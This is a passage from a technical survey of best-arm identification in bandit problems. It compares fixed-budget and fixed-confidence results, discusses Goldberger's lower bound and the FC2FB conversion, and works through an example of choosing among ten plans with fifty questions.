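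Suppose there are three options and, by bad luck, the answers so far make option 1 look best, option 2 slightly worse and option 3 hopeless. Option 2 might actually be the best, which questions about options 1 and 2 would reveal. Or option 3 might be far better than both, which only questions about option 3 would reveal. The learner has to divide its queries before it knows which of these is true. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of queries given to each option. Goldberger chooses the options' values so that the error falls at w₁ + w₂ times the benchmark's rate in the first case and at most 5.83w₃ times in the second. The best compromise gives option 3 about 15% of the queries, and both rates are then 85% of the benchmark's. Matching the benchmark's error therefore takes 1.17 times as many queries.

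Each further option adds another possible mistake. For K options the factor is at least

1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², where j runs from 3 to K,

which is 1.80 for ten options and always more than 1 + (log K)/8.

This problem does not arise with fixed confidence, where performance is measured by the average number of queries, which depends mostly on runs in which the estimates are roughly right. A learner misled by early answers can also keep querying until the evidence is strong enough. With a fixed budget, the error comes entirely from the misleading runs. In that setting, how hard a problem is depends partly on which other problems the method was designed to handle.

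Qin asked whether any method can do at least as well as equal sampling on every problem. Goldberger reports that in 2025 Guido Imbens and colleagues found an elimination method that does so for three or more options with equal Gaussian noise. With two options and yes-or-no answers, any method that does better than equal sampling at some success rates does worse at others.

### Turning fixed confidence into a fixed budget

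*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* seems at first to contradict Goldberger. Its procedure, FC2FB, runs a fixed-confidence method in stages, using a larger δ at each stage. If the original method needs A log(1/δ) queries, FC2FB needs about A log(A/δ), multiplied by a factor of order log log(1/δ), and doesn't require A as an input.

The two results are consistent because they use different standards of precision. Goldberger's theorem concerns the exact rate at which the error falls when the budget is very large, so even a factor of 1.17 or 1.80 counts as failure. The guarantee for FC2FB ignores constants and logarithms, so it allows even a loss that grows with log K. Together, the results imply that T* is a reasonable rough guide to the difficulty of a fixed-budget problem, but that no method can match it exactly on every problem.

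The analysis of the FC2FB conversion doesn't cover methods whose guarantees hold only as δ goes to zero, such as Track-and-Stop. The conversion also discards the answers from every stage that fails. In simulations with 32 options, it made fewer errors than Sequential Halving except at the smallest budget, 1,000 queries. With ten plans and fifty questions, the recommended settings give two stages of 25 questions, with δ at 13.5% and then 37%. If FC2FB used successive elimination, it would drop a plan after two answers only if the plan trailed by nearly 5 points, even in the more lenient stage. When the true gaps are about 1 point, neither stage would normally finish, and FC2FB would return an arbitrary plan.

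### What remains open when options share features

For linear models with fixed confidence, the limit for small δ is known to be T* = 2ψ*, and Jedra and Proutiere and others designed algorithms to reach it. At ordinary error rates, RAGE's guarantee for transductive problems still contains extra logarithms, and nobody has found a counterpart to gap entropy. Yao and colleagues note that their theorems cover only independent options and that structured problems would need further analysis. The example of one good option among 100 suggests that a counterpart to gap entropy would have to reflect how hard it is to find the informative queries, as well as the gaps.

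Less is known for fixed budgets. According to Maynard-Zhang and colleagues, the existing lower bound for the ordinary linear problem is for the worst-case list of options, and no bound yet accounts for which options are on the list. The version in which the person's weights change over time is better understood, because the group's own upper and lower bounds for it agree up to constants.

Yang and Tan's paper on OD-LinBAI, *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021), proposed looking for an algorithm that is optimal for each set of values. Goldberger's theorem now rules out such an algorithm in general, because a list of unrelated options is a special case of the linear model. One might still exist for particular lists whose options share many features.

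Fiez and colleagues left fixed budgets for transductive problems to later work, and the FC2FB conversion fills part of that gap. It gives Peace, the algorithm that avoids the union bound, an error probability of exp(−T/ψ*), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, once the budget T exceeds the order of γ* + ψ* + d. The exponent for the earlier fixed-budget version of Peace had γ* + ψ* in place of ψ*. FC2FB also applies to RAGE, whose guarantee has the form the conversion requires.

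### Which theory fits fifty questions?

A person who will answer only fifty questions sets a very small fixed budget. The proven bounds give no information at this size. For ten plans with gaps of 1 and noise of variance 1, Khair and Komiyama's error bounds for both timetables are above 100% at fifty answers and fall below 5% only after about 1,070. The true error is much lower. Asking about each plan five times and choosing the one with the highest average finds the best plan 74% of the time.

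When the gaps are small, the probability of naming the best plan is a poor measure of success. In the example with one plan worth 7.0, one worth 6.9 and eight worth 6.5, five answers per plan identify the best one only 32% of the time. Another 24% of the time they pick the runner-up, which is worth only 0.1 less. On average, the chosen plan is worth 0.24 less than the best, compared with 0.41 less for a plan picked at random. *Box Thirding* (2026), on identification with too few samples, discusses a measure that accounts for the size of the error: the probability that the chosen option falls short of the best by more than ε, as a function of the budget. With ε = 0.1, that probability is 44% here, compared with a 68% probability of missing the best plan.

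A stopping rule can still end the questions early when the best plan is obvious, but few choices are clear enough for that. At δ = 5%, with five answers per plan, the leading plan would have to be about 1.9 points ahead of every other plan, even under the lower of the thresholds described for Track-and-Stop.

Shared features help more than a better schedule for the ratings. If the linear model is right and two features describe all ten plans, a G-optimal design of fifty ratings estimates every plan's value with a typical error of at most about 0.2, compared with 0.45 when the plans share no features.
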